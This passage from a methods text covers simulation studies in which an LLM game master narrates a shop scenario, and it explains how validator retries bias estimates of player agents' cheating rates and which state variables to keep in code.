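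Extra model calls are another drawback. A game master that makes one call per turn needs two if the proposal and the narration are separate, and three if an auditor also checks each description, not counting retries. Each extra call can also fail, as the memory updates did in Chen and colleagues' stories. A failed check should trigger a retry or a pause, because ending runs early can bias the estimate.

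Structured state is easiest to justify for a few variables on which the verdict depends. Structuring the whole world adds more rules that can be wrong, and a current model may narrate most of the other details well enough without them.

### How rejected turns change the sample

When a validator rejects a faulty draft and the game master writes another, the run continues differently than it would have with the original draft. Even a validator that never makes a mistake can therefore change how often players misbehave.

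Let $p(e)$ be the probability that the game master drafts outcome $e$, and $v(e)$ the probability that the validator accepts it. If the game master keeps trying until a draft passes, the probability of each outcome becomes

$$p'(e) = \frac{p(e)\,v(e)}{\sum_{e'} p(e')\,v(e')}$$

Drafted and accepted outcomes have the same distribution only if the validator accepts all outcomes equally often. Suppose Ben sells Ana a cracked lantern, and the game master decides whether she notices. She notices in half of its drafts. These drafts are more complicated because they involve an argument and a demand for money, so 40% of them contain an error, compared with 10% of the others. After the validator rejects the drafts with errors, Ana notices in $0.30/(0.30+0.45)$, or 40%, of runs. If Ben cheats the next customer 10% of the time when Ana has caught him and 30% of the time when she hasn't, his cheating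 rate rises from 20% to 22%, even though every accepted draft is correct.

The researcher can keep retries from affecting the outcome by fixing the outcome before the game master describes it. A random number determines whether Ana notices, and the game master then rewrites its description until it matches.

Repairs can have larger effects. One of Clerc and colleagues' designs behaves exactly like their open one until the story reaches a dead end, for instance because the player has killed the wolf too early. It then searches for new events that would make the ending reachable and inserts them. The share of sessions that reached the ending rose from 52% to 80%, while the share of player proposals applied unchanged fell from 44% to 27%. A study that counted early killings would include runs that would otherwise have stopped but instead continued for a long time, with events chosen to bring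 about a particular ending.

The effect on the violation rate therefore needs its own measurement. One way is to run the simulation twice, with the same scenarios and players. In one version the validator intervenes, and in the other it only records what it would have rejected. The two versions are identical until the first rejection, which gives a useful limit. If $\phi$ is the probability that a run contains at least one rejection, the recorded rates can differ by at most $\phi$:

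$$|p_{\text{on}} - p_{\text{off}}| \le \phi$$

If the validator would reject something in only 1% of runs, its effect can't exceed one percentage point. This limit doesn't apply to a change that affects the run from the start, such as a new memory or a longer prompt. Chen and colleagues note that their comparison measured each design's total effect on the runs, not the effect of one component on a fixed story, because the stories and later options diverged even though the runs shared an opening and a schedule of choices.

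When $\phi$ is larger, comparing complete runs takes a lot of computation. An 80% chance of detecting a change in the violation rate from 5% to 8%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 1,050 runs of each version. Restarting only the affected runs, using the paired continuations from the previous section, takes less computation. Suppose the validator rejects a draft in 30 of 200 runs. The researcher continues each of the 30 ten times with the rejected draft and ten times with its replacement, and finds violations in 18% of the first group and 12% of the second. This 6-point difference applies to 15% of the runs, so the intervention lowers the recorded rate across all 200 by $0.15 \times 6$, or about 0.9 percentage points.

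The researcher may have wanted some or all of that reduction. Reviewers can check how many of the extra violations in the first group were spurious. If most were, the validator is removing false misconduct, but if most were real decisions by Ben's model in a world that had not misled it, it is changing the conduct that the study set out to measure.

### Choosing which variables to structure

When choosing what to keep in structured state, researchers should start with the property being checked, because errors in the variables it mentions can directly change the verdict. They can then work backwards to what each variable depends on.

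| Order | Variables in Ben's shop | Why they matter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each player's coins, the lantern's holder, the agreed sale and the turn on which Ben accepted payment | The delivery property refers to them |
| 2 | Ben's stock and who is in the shop | They determine whether Ben is able to deliver |
| 3 | Rent and complaints from cheated customers | They affect whether cheating pays |
| 4 | What each player has seen or heard | It affects their decisions and shows whether a false statement was a lie |
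| Leave to the narration | The weather, the furniture and the lantern's colour | Errors here rarely affect a verdict |

The first group should be in code before the first run. For the others, the researcher can run a small pilot, count the errors for each variable, and multiply by the share that could have changed the verdict. If the game master gets Ben's stock wrong 12 times in 100 runs and half of those errors could matter, the result is 6. If it gets the weather wrong 30 times and one error in a hundred could matter, the result is 0.3, so stock should be put in code first.

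The ranking depends on the property being studied. If the study tested whether Ben lies about the lantern's colour, colour would rank first. A researcher who adds a second property to an existing simulation should rank the variables again, because the old structure may not protect any of the variables the new property depends on.
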